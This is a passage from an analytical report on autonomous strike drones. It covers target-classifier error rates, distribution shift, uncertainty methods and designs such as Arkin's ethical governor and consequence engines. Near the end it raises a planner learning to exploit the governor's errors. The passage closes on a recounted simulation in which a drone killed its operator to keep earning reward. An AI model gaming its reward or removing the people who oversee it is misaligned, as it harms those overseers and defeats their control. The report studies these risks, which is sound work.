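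Requiring a second look helps a great deal if the errors are independent, but a mistake on the first look often makes a mistake on the second more likely. A lorry carrying long pipes will probably resemble a launcher both times, since the pipes are still there and the classifier has the same training. If half the false alarms repeat, only 48 per cent of alarms are correct. Looking from another side or with an infrared camera should make errors less likely to repeat. Sending a second drone with the same software and camera may add less than commanders expect.

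### Who should set the threshold

A threshold quantifies the doubt at which the law presumes that a person is a civilian. At 95 per cent, an alarm alone would not permit a strike under either single-look setting. Two looks with independent errors would narrowly meet the threshold.

Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. Let C be the harm of striking a civilian vehicle, B the benefit of destroying a launcher, and p the probability that the object is a launcher. Striking is better on average than holding fire when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C). A threshold of 95 per cent therefore treats hitting a civilian vehicle as 19 times as bad as sparing a launcher, and 99 per cent treats it as 99 times as bad. The law sets no such ratio, and it is doubtful that the presumption is a trade-off of this kind. But an engineer who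 chooses 95 per cent because it gives good test results is still choosing a ratio, perhaps without noticing.

For that reason, the choice of threshold seems to belong to commanders and their legal advisers, subject to a minimum set by national policy. The engineers' job is to report the error rates at each possible threshold, and those figures need an independent check. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) illustrates why with an invented case. A military buys a radar system for detecting small drones and requires at least 85 per cent accuracy. The manufacturer meets the figure with data from clear, dry weather, some of which an employee manipulated, and refuses to disclose its methods. A hailstorm later makes the system trigger too early, and the defenders lose their base.

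Janssens and Middeldorp want governments to require developers to register their data and test design in advance, and argue that a trustworthy accuracy figure matters more than a high one. Overall accuracy can be nearly meaningless when targets are rare. For example, a classifier that never reported a launcher in the search area would be 99 per cent accurate.

### New places, angles and weather

Error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another, because the images a system processes in use can differ from the images it was trained on. Engineers call this difference distribution shift.

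The clearest recent measurements come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radio echoes and works at night. For the dataset *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a drone carried this kind of radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. The best of ten classifiers identified the vehicle type correctly 96.4 per cent of the time when the training and test images came from similar conditions. The best result fell to 33.6 per cent when the classifiers were trained on images from sandy ground and bare soil and tested on images from a city, a factory and woodland.

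*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) gives one reason, which is that a classifier can use the background as a clue to the vehicle. With the vehicles blanked out of both the training and test images, a classifier still named the right vehicle 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. With whole images, accuracy fell from 96.8 per cent on the training scenes to 22.8 per cent on new ones. Showing the classifier only the vehicle raised accuracy on new scenes to 30.8 per cent. A model first trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its result for new scenes lies within the range that *ATRNet-STAR* reports.

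These figures show that a test on familiar ground is weak evidence of performance elsewhere. They don't mean that a drone would strike the wrong kind of object three times out of four, because telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling launchers from everything else, and confusing two models of car would do no harm.

Viewing angle also affects accuracy. When the *ATRNet-STAR* team trained classifiers on images taken looking down at 15 degrees, the best was right 63.2 per cent of the time on images taken at 30 degrees and 21.3 per cent at 60. A drone that searches from a distance and then dives steeply could pass through a similar range of angles in one attack.

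In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of weather using a simulated city seen from above. A detector trained in clear weather had a precision of 0.75 on clear images, meaning that 75 per cent of its detections were right. On three test sets that mixed effects such as rain, fog and dust, its precision fell to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.16. Detectors trained in one kind of bad weather did better, at 0.40 to 0.63, so training in difficult conditions helps but does not solve the problem.

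Infrared cameras find warm engines in the dark, but detection can become less accurate when the images change. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), one version of an infrared detector scored 82.2 on clean images, 51.0 with motion blur and 13.9 with snow. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) adds that a change in how the camera converts heat into colours can shift the image data even when the scene is the same. Text that the camera prints over its images can also mislead the detector. A routine camera replacement could therefore invalidate earlier tests.

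### Small targets, camouflage and decoys

Public results on military vehicles are more limited. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on footage from military sites in France and Norway. It used average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. The best score on aerial footage was 27.1, from a detector with extra training on civilian drone images. Under a stricter version of the score, no detector reached 10 on small objects seen from the air.

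The test measured what a force could do without military training images, so a force with its own would probably do better. Some of the low scores also came from boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters if the aim is to find the tank. But the task was easier than the drone's, because Liezenga and colleagues merged civilian and military vehicles into a single class, so a detector could score perfectly without telling a tank from a car.

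In the launcher mission, the drone has to recognize small objects. To search the whole area in one pass, it needs a view 1 km wide. If its camera has 4,000 pixels across, each pixel covers 25 cm, and a launcher 10 m long and 3 m wide fills about 40 by 12 pixels. That is 480 pixels, less than half the study's 1,024-pixel cutoff for small objects. The drone would have to zoom in or fly lower to get a proper look, which takes time away from the search.

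Armies also try to prevent recognition by camouflaging their vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. Its average precision was 86.6 on similar photographs and 56.8 on vehicles hidden by branches, nets or special coverings. Using an image generator to add camouflage to the training photographs raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the vehicles, a cruder method, raised it from 56.8 to 62.6. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were still clearly visible, so the scores may not apply to photographs taken from a drone.

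Camouflage mainly causes the drone to miss launchers, while decoys cause false alarms. An inflatable launcher with a heater inside can match both the shape and the warmth in a target profile. If the drone strikes it, the attacker loses a munition and endangers anyone living nearby. Crews can also hide real launchers under the canvas of ordinary lorries. If the attacker responds by adding canvas-covered lorries to the target profile, civilians who drive similar lorries are put at risk. An enemy who captures a drone could also search for paint patterns that its classifier misreads.

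Drones with the same software may all make the same mistake, whatever its cause. If a force sends out 100 drones whose classifier mistakes a common make of fire engine for a launcher, they might all attack fire engines on the same afternoon, and nobody could recall them if their links were jammed. Independent human crews would probably make different mistakes in different places. One software update can correct a shared fault in every drone, but only if somebody discovers the fault, which is difficult when loitering munitions destroy themselves and their recordings on impact.

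### People who surrender or are wounded

Detecting a person is comparatively easy at close range. Large images of people were the only category in which any detector Liezenga and colleagues tested scored above 60 on the stricter measure. But the law requires an attacker to know more than whether a person is present.

In a report from Geneva carried by WGCU, Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, worries that autonomous weapons will be unable to tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. Based on the technology she has seen, she said, the machines do not understand "contextual signals" as a human does, and the risk of misidentification is "incredibly high". She gave no error rates, and her judgement covers only present technology.

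Recognition software also needs reliable labels, which are not always available. An engineer can check whether a training image shows a launcher by inspecting the vehicle, but even an expert may be unable to tell from footage whether a man lying in a field was wounded or taking cover. Without correct labels, engineers cannot measure how often the software is wrong, so a 95 per cent threshold has no clear meaning. Direct participation in hostilities is even harder to label because it can depend on what a person intends.

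Image resolution also limits recognition. At 25 cm per pixel, a person seen from above is about two pixels wide, which is too small for any software to detect raised hands. A closer view would show them, but gestures would still be hard to recognize because they unfold over several seconds and people make them in different ways.

Even the order never to strike when people are visible near the launcher fails if the crew are inside the cab or the drone is too high to see them.

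### Holding fire when unsure

Many ordinary classifiers have to choose one of the classes they know, even for an object unlike anything in their training. Shaya tested a classifier that had training images of most vehicles from the current viewing angle but lacked them for a few. When the available images of those few were taken 45 degrees away from the test images, the classifier labelled 89.5 per cent of the test images as another vehicle that it knew from that angle. A classifier trained without images of fire engines could likewise label one a launcher.

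Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise such unfamiliar inputs so that the system can abstain. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes a method that compares patterns inside the network with those from familiar classes and estimates the probability that an image belongs to none of them. The method rejected many unknown images and some made to deceive it. According to the survey, detection is hard because unknown objects are far more varied than known ones. The benchmark *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) counts unknown objects that a detector overlooks separately from those it mistakes for known ones. A drone that overlooks an ambulance would treat the ground there as empty, whereas a drone that misclassifies it might target it.

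Ngu and colleagues tested a simpler approach, in which software learned rules for spotting likely mistakes, such as that boxes around pedestrians and vehicles should not overlap, and discarded the suspect detections. The clear-weather detector's precision on the three mixed-weather sets rose from 0.50, 0.35 and 0.16 to 0.65, 0.62 and 0.54. The share of objects it found fell slightly, with the largest drop from 35 to 30 per cent. Despite the large improvement in precision, at least a third of the remaining detections were still wrong.

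Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a list of plausible ones. Engineers run the classifier on labelled images from outside the training set and, for each image, subtract the probability it gave to the correct class from 1. With 99 images and a tolerated error of 10 per cent, they sort the results and take the 90th smallest. If that number is 0.6, the list for a new object includes every class with a probability of at least 0.4. An object scored 0.84 for launcher gets only the label "launcher". One scored 0.48 for launcher and 0.44 for tanker gets both labels, and if no class reaches 0.4, the list is empty. The drone could be ordered to strike only when "launcher" is the sole entry.

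The method guarantees that the list contains the true class at least 90 per cent of the time, on average, if new images come from the same distribution as the 99. Pourkamali-Anaraki applied it to frames from drone videos of seven kinds of event, such as floods and traffic collisions, and concluded that it gives useful estimates of uncertainty even with few labelled images. Three things weaken the guarantee in the launcher mission.

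A new landscape or a snowfall breaks the assumption about the data distribution, which is when the drone most needs a reliable measure of its uncertainty. Software can watch for such changes, but *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that judging the monitoring tools only by their accuracy overlooks how long they take to reach a decision. This delay matters because a warning is useless once the drone has dived at its target.

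The average can also hide failure on rare classes. If the list were wrong for all ten launchers and right for the other 990 vehicles, it would still be right 99 per cent of the time. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) found a milder form of this in software that checks identity photographs. The method met its overall target but fell well short on the rare photographs that broke the requirements. Calibrating each class separately brought the average for the rare class close to 90 per cent. A guarantee for individual objects also assumes that objects in the same image are independent, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes, but vehicles in a convoy are not independent.

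Even separate calibration at 90 per cent allows the list to omit the true class for up to one civilian vehicle in ten. In the worst case, 99 civilian vehicles in the search area would be listed only as "launcher". To lower the limit to one in a thousand, engineers would need at least 999 calibration images of every civilian class, taken in conditions like those of the mission.

As a simpler precaution, Shaya suggests comparing the current viewing angle with the angles in the training images and passing the case to an analyst if the gap is large. A jammed drone can't contact an analyst, but if it is a multirotor, it can fly to an angle that the training images cover and leave the target alone if the result is still unclear. This makes abstention more practical for a parked launcher than for a moving one.

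### Comparison with human mistakes

People also misidentify targets, sometimes even after long observation. On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew followed an aid worker's car around Kabul for hours, believing it belonged to an attacker. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon admitted the mistake the following month. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias, among other causes. The crew's first suspicion influenced how they interpreted what they saw later, so their repeated observations were no more independent than repeated outputs from the same classifier.

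One disaster can't establish an error rate without a record of how often crews identified their targets correctly. A fair comparison would show people and software the same images, with launchers as rare as they are in the field, and count both missed launchers and false alarms. The people should have the time and image quality they would have in combat, because a tired operator with a shaky video link is easier to outperform than an analyst with an hour to study several views.

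In the launcher mission, jamming prevents anyone from seeing the images. The commander's realistic alternatives to the autonomous drone may be an artillery strike on the wood where someone saw a launcher an hour ago, a drone on a fibre-optic cable, or no attack. The autonomous drone's error rate could be lower than the artillery strike's and higher than the cable-guided drone's. If there is no attack, the danger to civilians comes from the launcher's rockets.

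## Checking each strike against encoded rules: the ethical governor

Before a drone acts on a classifier's output, its software has to check that output against the map, the time and the drone's orders. The best-known design for this step is the ethical governor, a module between the software that proposes a strike and the hardware that carries it out. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a prototype with US Army funding. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes it as a deliberate bottleneck that forces a second opinion before a robot uses lethal force. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe bounds.

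### From a proposed strike to a list of facts

The governor starts work when the targeting software proposes a strike, and doesn't search for targets itself. It first turns data from sensors, maps and orders into assertions, which are statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It recomputes these each time it checks a proposal. The classifier's certainty about the target must also reach a threshold that people set before the mission. If it doesn't, the aircraft must not fire, although it could fly somewhere with a better view.

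The governor then compares the assertions with a list of constraints. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, and contains a logical condition, a plain-language description for the operator, and a switch that makes it active or inactive. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when the software has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Constraints from the law of war are stored in long-term memory, and changing them requires "two-key" permission. Constraints from the rules of engagement are stored in short-term memory because they differ from mission to mission.

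### The permission rule

Let F be the set of active prohibitions and O the set of active obligations. A proposed strike passes the test if:

(∀f ∈ F: ¬f) ∧ (∃o ∈ O: o)

A strike is allowed only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. An obligation here is an order to attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". It comes from the rules of engagement, since the law of war never requires an attack. If no order covers the target, the aircraft holds fire even when nothing forbids the strike. It also holds fire if an order and a prohibition both apply.

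The original governor requires a strike to fulfil at least one obligation. Later descriptions are sometimes less precise. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) says the governor vetoes an action that leaves obligations unfulfilled, which could suggest that a strike must fulfil all of them.

A strike must satisfy the formula, but throughout the process the aircraft must also have authority to use lethal force, there must be a military need, and a person must have assumed responsibility. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and sends friendly forces an instruction to take them prisoner. This only works if the sensors can recognise surrender, which is the harder problem.

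### Choosing a weapon and a firing position

A strike that passes the permission rule goes to the collateral damage estimator, which starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and checks every release position from which that weapon would destroy it. The estimator discards positions that would violate a prohibition. For each remaining position, it calculates a total the paper calls carnage, which covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. It keeps the position with the lowest total and checks whether that total is acceptable. If it isn't, the estimator moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon has an acceptable release position, the governor blocks the strike.

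The ethical governor uses a table to determine how much collateral damage is acceptable for each level of military necessity, graded from 1 to 5. A target at level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 justifies low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical. The level 5 value would be hard to defend in law because it permits a strike regardless of how much harm the strike would do.

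*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge whether a response is proportional. The prototype avoids that inference by looking up an answer, but someone still has to decide that a convoy rates a 2 and how many deaths count as "low". These decisions make up most of the proportionality judgement.

### What the simulations tested

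Arkin and colleagues ran the prototype in their laboratory's robot simulator, with an uncrewed aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. They set the targeting software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. The targets had a military necessity value of 2.

In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The software treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the governor applied a prohibition and blocked the strike. If the soldiers had gathered in an open field with civilian mourners, the outcome would have depended on whether the aircraft detected the mourners and on the table's rating for their deaths.

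In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy itself, and an order required attacks on convoys. The estimator rejected a release position that would have damaged the hospital and kept searching until it found one that spared both buildings, though a strike from there might still kill the people in the taxi.

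That result shows how an ordinary programming choice can settle a legal question. The estimator accepts the first weapon that has an acceptable position, without comparing it with a smaller one. In the prototype's invented statistics, a GBU-12 has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a small convoy and can hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet (610 m) away. A Hellfire has a 20 per cent chance and a civilian danger radius of 20 feet (6 m). Four Hellfires with independent results would have a chance of 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, and might have spared the taxi. The duty to minimise civilian harm as far as feasible could favour either choice, but the code tries the GBU-12 first and accepts it before anyone considers the Hellfires.

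In the same statistics, the GBU-12 has a radius of 500 feet (152 m) for damage to buildings. A strike 300 m from a hospital would therefore pass a rule against damaging hospitals, even though people in the hospital's grounds would be within the radius for civilian casualties. The estimator would count them as carnage, which it can weigh against military necessity, rather than as a violation.

In both scenarios the aircraft had already identified the enemy correctly and had the locations of the protected buildings, so the tests showed that the logic worked on accurate inputs. They did not cover mistaken identity, an unmapped clinic, a soldier trying to surrender or a civilian who walks into view late. Arkin and colleagues report no error rates, no comparison with human crews and no flight by a real aircraft.

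### The adaptor, the advisor and the override

The governor is one part of a larger architecture. Arkin's summary, reproduced in *robot ethics*, a page from the arts and science network FoAM, lists three others. One builds the constraints into the planning software so that it proposes fewer forbidden strikes. The other two are the ethical adaptor and the responsibility advisor.

If a strike does more harm than the estimator predicted, the adaptor raises a stored number that Arkin calls guilt, and it takes weapons out of use as the number grows. This makes sense for an aircraft that fires several times and can observe the results. A drone that destroys itself on impact can't correct its own behaviour afterwards, and a force whose communications are jammed can't pass the correction to its other drones.

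*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2016) presents a prototype advisor that informs operators of their responsibility before a mission, and discusses what follows if an operator overrides the governor. An override is easy to program because each constraint has a switch, and the governor does not apply a constraint that an operator has turned off. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would receive a message for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal engagements.

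Overriding the governor to stop a strike can mean losing a target, but overriding it to allow a forbidden strike can kill civilians. A force could therefore let any operator stop a strike and require two people to allow a forbidden one. In the launcher mission, operators can do neither once jamming starts.

It isn't clear that any armed force has adopted the design. Arkin told Hyman that he had handed in the project and received little or no feedback from the Defense Department, though the department kept talking to him. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) have since extended the ideas to civilian work, including care of the elderly and robot nannies, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. *Practical Challenges* describes a version that monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

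### The launcher mission in pseudocode

A governor for the launcher mission could need only a short list of rules. The drone carries one warhead, so it can choose only the aim point and the direction of its dive. The commander sets the limit of one expected civilian casualty.

```
REPEAT while the mission is authorised
       and a commander has accepted responsibility:

  strike = next proposal from the targeting software
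  facts  = assertions from camera, map, clock and position

  IF probability that the target is a launcher < 0.95:
      hold fire, look again from another side

  ELSE IF any prohibition is true:
      - aim point is outside the search area
      - more than two hours have passed since take-off
      - aim point is less than 300 m from the hospital
      - target is a medical vehicle
      - crew are surrendering or wounded
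      hold fire, record the reason, continue searching

  ELSE IF no obligation is true:
      - launcher is warm or has moved since the first sighting
      hold fire, continue searching

  ELSE:
      FOR each aim point and dive direction
          that would destroy the launcher:
          discard it if it makes any prohibition true
          harm = expected civilian casualties
      IF no option remains, or the lowest harm > 1:
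          hold fire, check again later
      ELSE:
          dive using the option with the lowest harm
```

Suppose the drone finds a warm object that it classifies as a launcher with 97 per cent probability, 320 m from the hospital and with an ambulance beside it. The strike meets the conditions of the obligation and of none of the prohibitions. The first aim point gives the 1.8 expected casualties calculated earlier for the two medics and the farmhouse. Aiming at the far end of the launcher lowers each medic's risk from 80 to 50 per cent and the total to 1.2, which is still above the limit, so the drone holds fire. Ten minutes later the ambulance drives off, leaving only the farmhouse's 0.2 expected casualties, and the drone attacks.

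The line about surrender blocks a strike only if the software has recorded that the crew are surrendering. If the drone is too high to see them, the software records no surrender, and a program that treats missing statements as false will let the strike proceed. A safer rule would hold fire unless the drone has looked closely enough to detect people and has found none. Poor visibility would then make the force lose a target instead of exposing people to an attack. Anyone who encodes prohibitions has to decide, for each one, whether missing information should block a strike.

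### Simulating outcomes before acting

Arkin's governor tests the strike that the targeting software proposes. The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory instead used a consequence engine, which simulates every action open to the robot and compares the results. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) illustrates this with a person walking towards a hole. The engine gives each outcome a severity of 0 if the person stays safe, 4 for a collision with the robot and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the person will fall unless the robot blocks the way, the robot breaks its usual rule against collisions because a collision has the lower score.

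Winfield's team tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, some of which played the humans. When one "human" headed for a hole, the robot diverted it every time. When two did, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. It did worse with two partly because it often lacked the time to reach them.

A consequence engine can account for the harm that results from doing nothing, which Arkin's governor does not. In the launcher mission, it could predict rockets falling on a town if the drone holds fire. But that prediction could also justify a strike inside the hospital zone, just as the fall justified the collision. The drone would have to forecast what the launcher's crew will do, where the rockets will land and whether people there have taken shelter. If planners want to rule out strikes in the hospital zone whatever the forecast, the engine has to discard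 them before comparing outcomes.

### Proving that the module follows its rules

Unlike testing, formal verification can cover every situation in a mathematical model. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the consequence engine as a separate program and used a model checker on it. This tool explores every possible run of a program and reports any that violates a stated property.

Their engine prioritizes protecting humans over protecting the robot. For each action, it adds up the severity of the outcomes for humans, and it keeps the actions with the lowest total. Among those, it keeps the ones that are best for the robot. It then chooses between the remaining actions by an ordinary criterion, such as distance to the goal.

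The simulation used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two simulated people had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. It did prove that if the robot believes a person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, that person never falls.

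Because such a proof concerns what a weapon "believes", it can show how the software uses its assertions but not whether they are true. Proofs of this kind are practical for a governor. With 20 true-or-false assertions there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and a computer can check each one to confirm that the program never permits a strike while a prohibition is true. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* reports that researchers have also used model checking on the ethical choices in an autonomous aircraft's plans.

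Ranking civilians first and the mission second would fit the law of war poorly. The program would hold fire whenever a strike posed the slightest risk to civilians, unless its simulation also counted the victims of the launcher's rockets. A strict ranking can't express proportionality, which permits some civilian harm for a large enough military advantage, even if engineers prove that the program follows the ranking perfectly.

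### Scoring a whole mission

In their 2026 proposal, *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues note that governors judge actions one at a time, while small deviations can add up. If a larger drone carries four munitions and each strike is expected to cause 0.9 civilian casualties, a governor with a limit of one per strike would approve all four, for an expected total of 3.6. The law judges each attack separately, but a commander might well want to limit the total.

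Mechanical conscience is a general framework for autonomous systems and is not specific to weapons. Each norm i gets a satisfaction function φᵢ, which is zero or more when the system complies and negative when it doesn't. The total deviation at any moment is:

Ψ = Σ αᵢ · max(0, −φᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the norm's weight. In this framework, mechanical guilt is the sum of Ψ over time, usually with later steps discounted. A filter then replaces each proposed action with the one that minimises the squared size of the correction plus η × Ψ, where η sets the strength of enforcement.

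This penalty can still allow a violation. Suppose orders also forbid flying within 300 m of the hospital, and the planned route passes at 290 m. If the filter moves the route outwards by d metres, with a norm weight of 1, it minimises d² + η(10 − d), where η is the enforcement strength. At η = 10 the best correction is 5 m, which leaves the drone inside the zone at 295 m. Only a strength of 20 or more moves it all the way out, and a deeper intrusion would need a higher strength. The framework's proofs establish that a best correction exists and that stronger enforcement never increases the expected guilt, but not that the guilt reaches zero.

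In one of the small simulations, four agents crossed a shared space, and without the filter they came too close to each other in 18.7 per cent of time steps. Applying the filter to each agent separately lowered the rate only to 17.9 per cent. Adding norms for pairs of agents and for the whole group cut it to 2.4 per cent, while task completion fell from 96.4 to 91.5 per cent. This suggests that a governor on each drone may miss harm caused by several drones acting together, such as two strikes that each push people towards the other. Batzorig and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared their framework with ethical governors or tested it on physical robots at scale.

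### Turning orders into executable clauses

The other proposal concerns who writes the constraints and how long they remain valid. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) for AI agents in business, government and defence. A military planner would write an ordinary operation order and pair paragraphs of it with rules that a computer can execute. The officer who approves the plan also approves the rules. Before each action, a component called the legal interlock allows the action, denies it or escalates the decision to a named person.

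Under AULA, a dedicated chip inside the drone would hold the clauses that must still work when jamming cuts the link, and a refusal would take effect in hardware. The drone's authority would lapse when it reached the plan's limits on area, time or type of target. For selected kinds of attack, a commander and a legal officer would each have to give approval. Escalation and live approvals need communications, so once jamming starts, the launcher drone could use only the decisions already on the chip.

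Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional mountain rescue drone and postpone discussion of lethal weapons to a later paper. They leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. They describe the safety benefits as design claims that still need a formal specification and a threat model, and simulation results are pending.

| Design | What exists | What remains a proposal |
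|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Prototype tested on a simulated aircraft | Use on an armed aircraft |
| Consequence engine | Laboratory tests on small robots | Use where people behave unpredictably |
| Verified consequence engine | Program checked on a 5 × 5 grid | Proofs that cover the physical world |
| Mechanical conscience | Mathematics and small simulations | Use on physical robots at scale, or on weapons |
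| AULA | Written architecture, with simulations under way | Enforcement of an armed mission |

### A second opinion from the same camera

Wrong inputs can cause errors in all of these designs. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure that a robot with a governor classifies people correctly, especially in wars where fighters wear no uniforms and even humans struggle to identify them. Arkin and colleagues call accurate identification a major assumption of their research, but believe it is ultimately achievable. A drone limited to attacking launchers doesn't have to identify fighters without uniforms, but it could still mistake a lorry for a launcher.

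The governor is also only partly independent of the targeting software. If both rely on the same classifier, an error that leads the software to propose a wrongful strike will also help that strike pass the governor's check. The governor adds independent information only when it uses another source, such as a map of hospitals. Arkin's design also draws on intelligence from a military network, but jamming would cut that off.

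Frequent checks can increase the chance that a random error permits a strike. Suppose a civilian lorry has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly passing each check, and the errors are independent. Over 100 checks, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Requiring several passes in a row would largely solve this problem, but not when the same error repeats from one check to the next.

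Supporters can reply that a governor still prevents some wrongful strikes. A drone that misidentifies a lorry 200 m from the hospital won't attack it, because the distance rule applies to any target. The governor is most useful for rules like this one, whose inputs are more reliable than the classifier's output.

### When rules conflict or run out

In Arkin's design, prohibitions on force can't conflict with each other, because holding fire satisfies them all, and they always override orders to attack. Other orders can still conflict when holding fire isn't enough. For example, a drone with a failing battery and a live warhead has to come down somewhere, and it may be unable to obey both an order to stay in the search area and an order not to land near houses. Arkin's governor controls only lethal force, so other software would have to rank those orders.

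Gaps in the rules are harder to deal with. The drone needs an obligation to attack, so it won't strike an object that no order mentions, but this doesn't protect surroundings that the constraints fail to cover. If a launcher is parked beside a tank of toxic chemicals and no constraint mentions chemicals, the strike can pass every check. Blycha and colleagues concede that AULA has the same limitation, since its clauses don't constrain anything they omit.

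Planners could close the gap by forbidding a strike unless the drone recognises everything within 100 m of the target. That would protect people near the chemical tank, but it would also prevent a strike on a launcher if the drone didn't recognise a hay bale or a broken plough nearby. Compared with a long list of prohibitions, a short list of permitted surroundings reduces the danger from things nobody thought of but makes the drone pass up more targets.

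### Blocking without planning

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) makes the opposite criticism, that the governor burdens a useful weapon. It argues that the governor only constrains strikes that other software has generated, slows decisions in combat, may block legitimate attacks and doesn't learn.

This criticism is partly right, because the governor can block a bad strike without finding a better one, and a drone whose governor rejects every proposal achieves nothing. But the estimator changes the weapon and the release position, the governor can ask the planner for another plan, and Arkin's wider architecture builds constraints into the planner too. The delay seems minor in the launcher mission, where a hovering drone needs far longer to get a second look than to check a few dozen conditions. The lack of learning also has an advantage, because engineers can verify fixed rules once but would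 have to check a learning system again after each change.

If engineers train a planner by rewarding strikes that a fixed governor approves, the planner may learn to exploit the governor's errors. For instance, it might choose the viewing angles from which the classifier most often reports a launcher, whether or not one is there. Keeping the governor out of the planner's training, or giving the governor a separate classifier, would reduce this risk.

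### Reversing the rules

A module that can predict and prevent harm also contains most of what it would need to cause harm. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two humanoid robots, each 60 cm tall. One played a human who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other knew the answer and could point at a button, walk to one or do nothing. About once a second, its software predicted the result of each option and scored it with this formula:

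q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the predicted final distance in metres between a player and the wrong button. If the human is heading for the wrong button and the robot does nothing, d is 0 and the human's score is about 0.08. If the robot points to the correct button, which is 1 m from the wrong one in this illustration, d is 1 and the score is above 0.99. The ethical robot therefore pointed to the correct button.

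Changing one line made the robot ignore the human's score and use its own, so it went straight to the correct button for itself. Putting a minus sign before the human's score in the same line made the robot aggressive. It pointed to the wrong button when the human was heading for the correct one, and did nothing when the human was already making a mistake.

Someone could make similar changes to Arkin's governor, such as switching off a prohibition or turning the list of hospitals the drone must avoid into a list of targets. This danger is limited, since hospital locations are often public and a force that wants to bomb a hospital doesn't need an ethical governor. Abilities that a simpler drone would lack, such as recognising medics or people trying to surrender, are more worrying.

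Vanderelst and Winfield consider requiring robots to confirm their ethical rules with a secure server before they can operate, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation. A jammed drone couldn't reach the server, so the check would have to happen before launch. A digital signature on the constraint file could reveal tampering by an outsider, but it wouldn't stop the military force that holds the signing key from changing the rules.

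## What can be guaranteed about a drone that learns

Engineers can check an ethical governor rule by rule because people wrote its rules. The software that flies the drone and proposes strikes may have few written rules. Engineers can instead train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. The result is typically a neural network, and nobody can read the network's numbers and tell what the drone will do near a hospital.

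Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each state that could follow an action, and a reward for each step. Training searches for a policy, which assigns an action to every state, with the highest average value of the return:

R = Σ γᵗ · rₜ

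Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A penalty is a negative reward in the same sum, so a large enough positive reward can outweigh it.

### The story of the drone that killed its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone in a simulation. It had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and an operator had the final say on each strike. According to Verdict, Hamilton said the operator sometimes refused to approve a strike, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. Training had reinforced destroying the missile sites as the preferred outcome, according to the conference summary quoted in Willison (2023).

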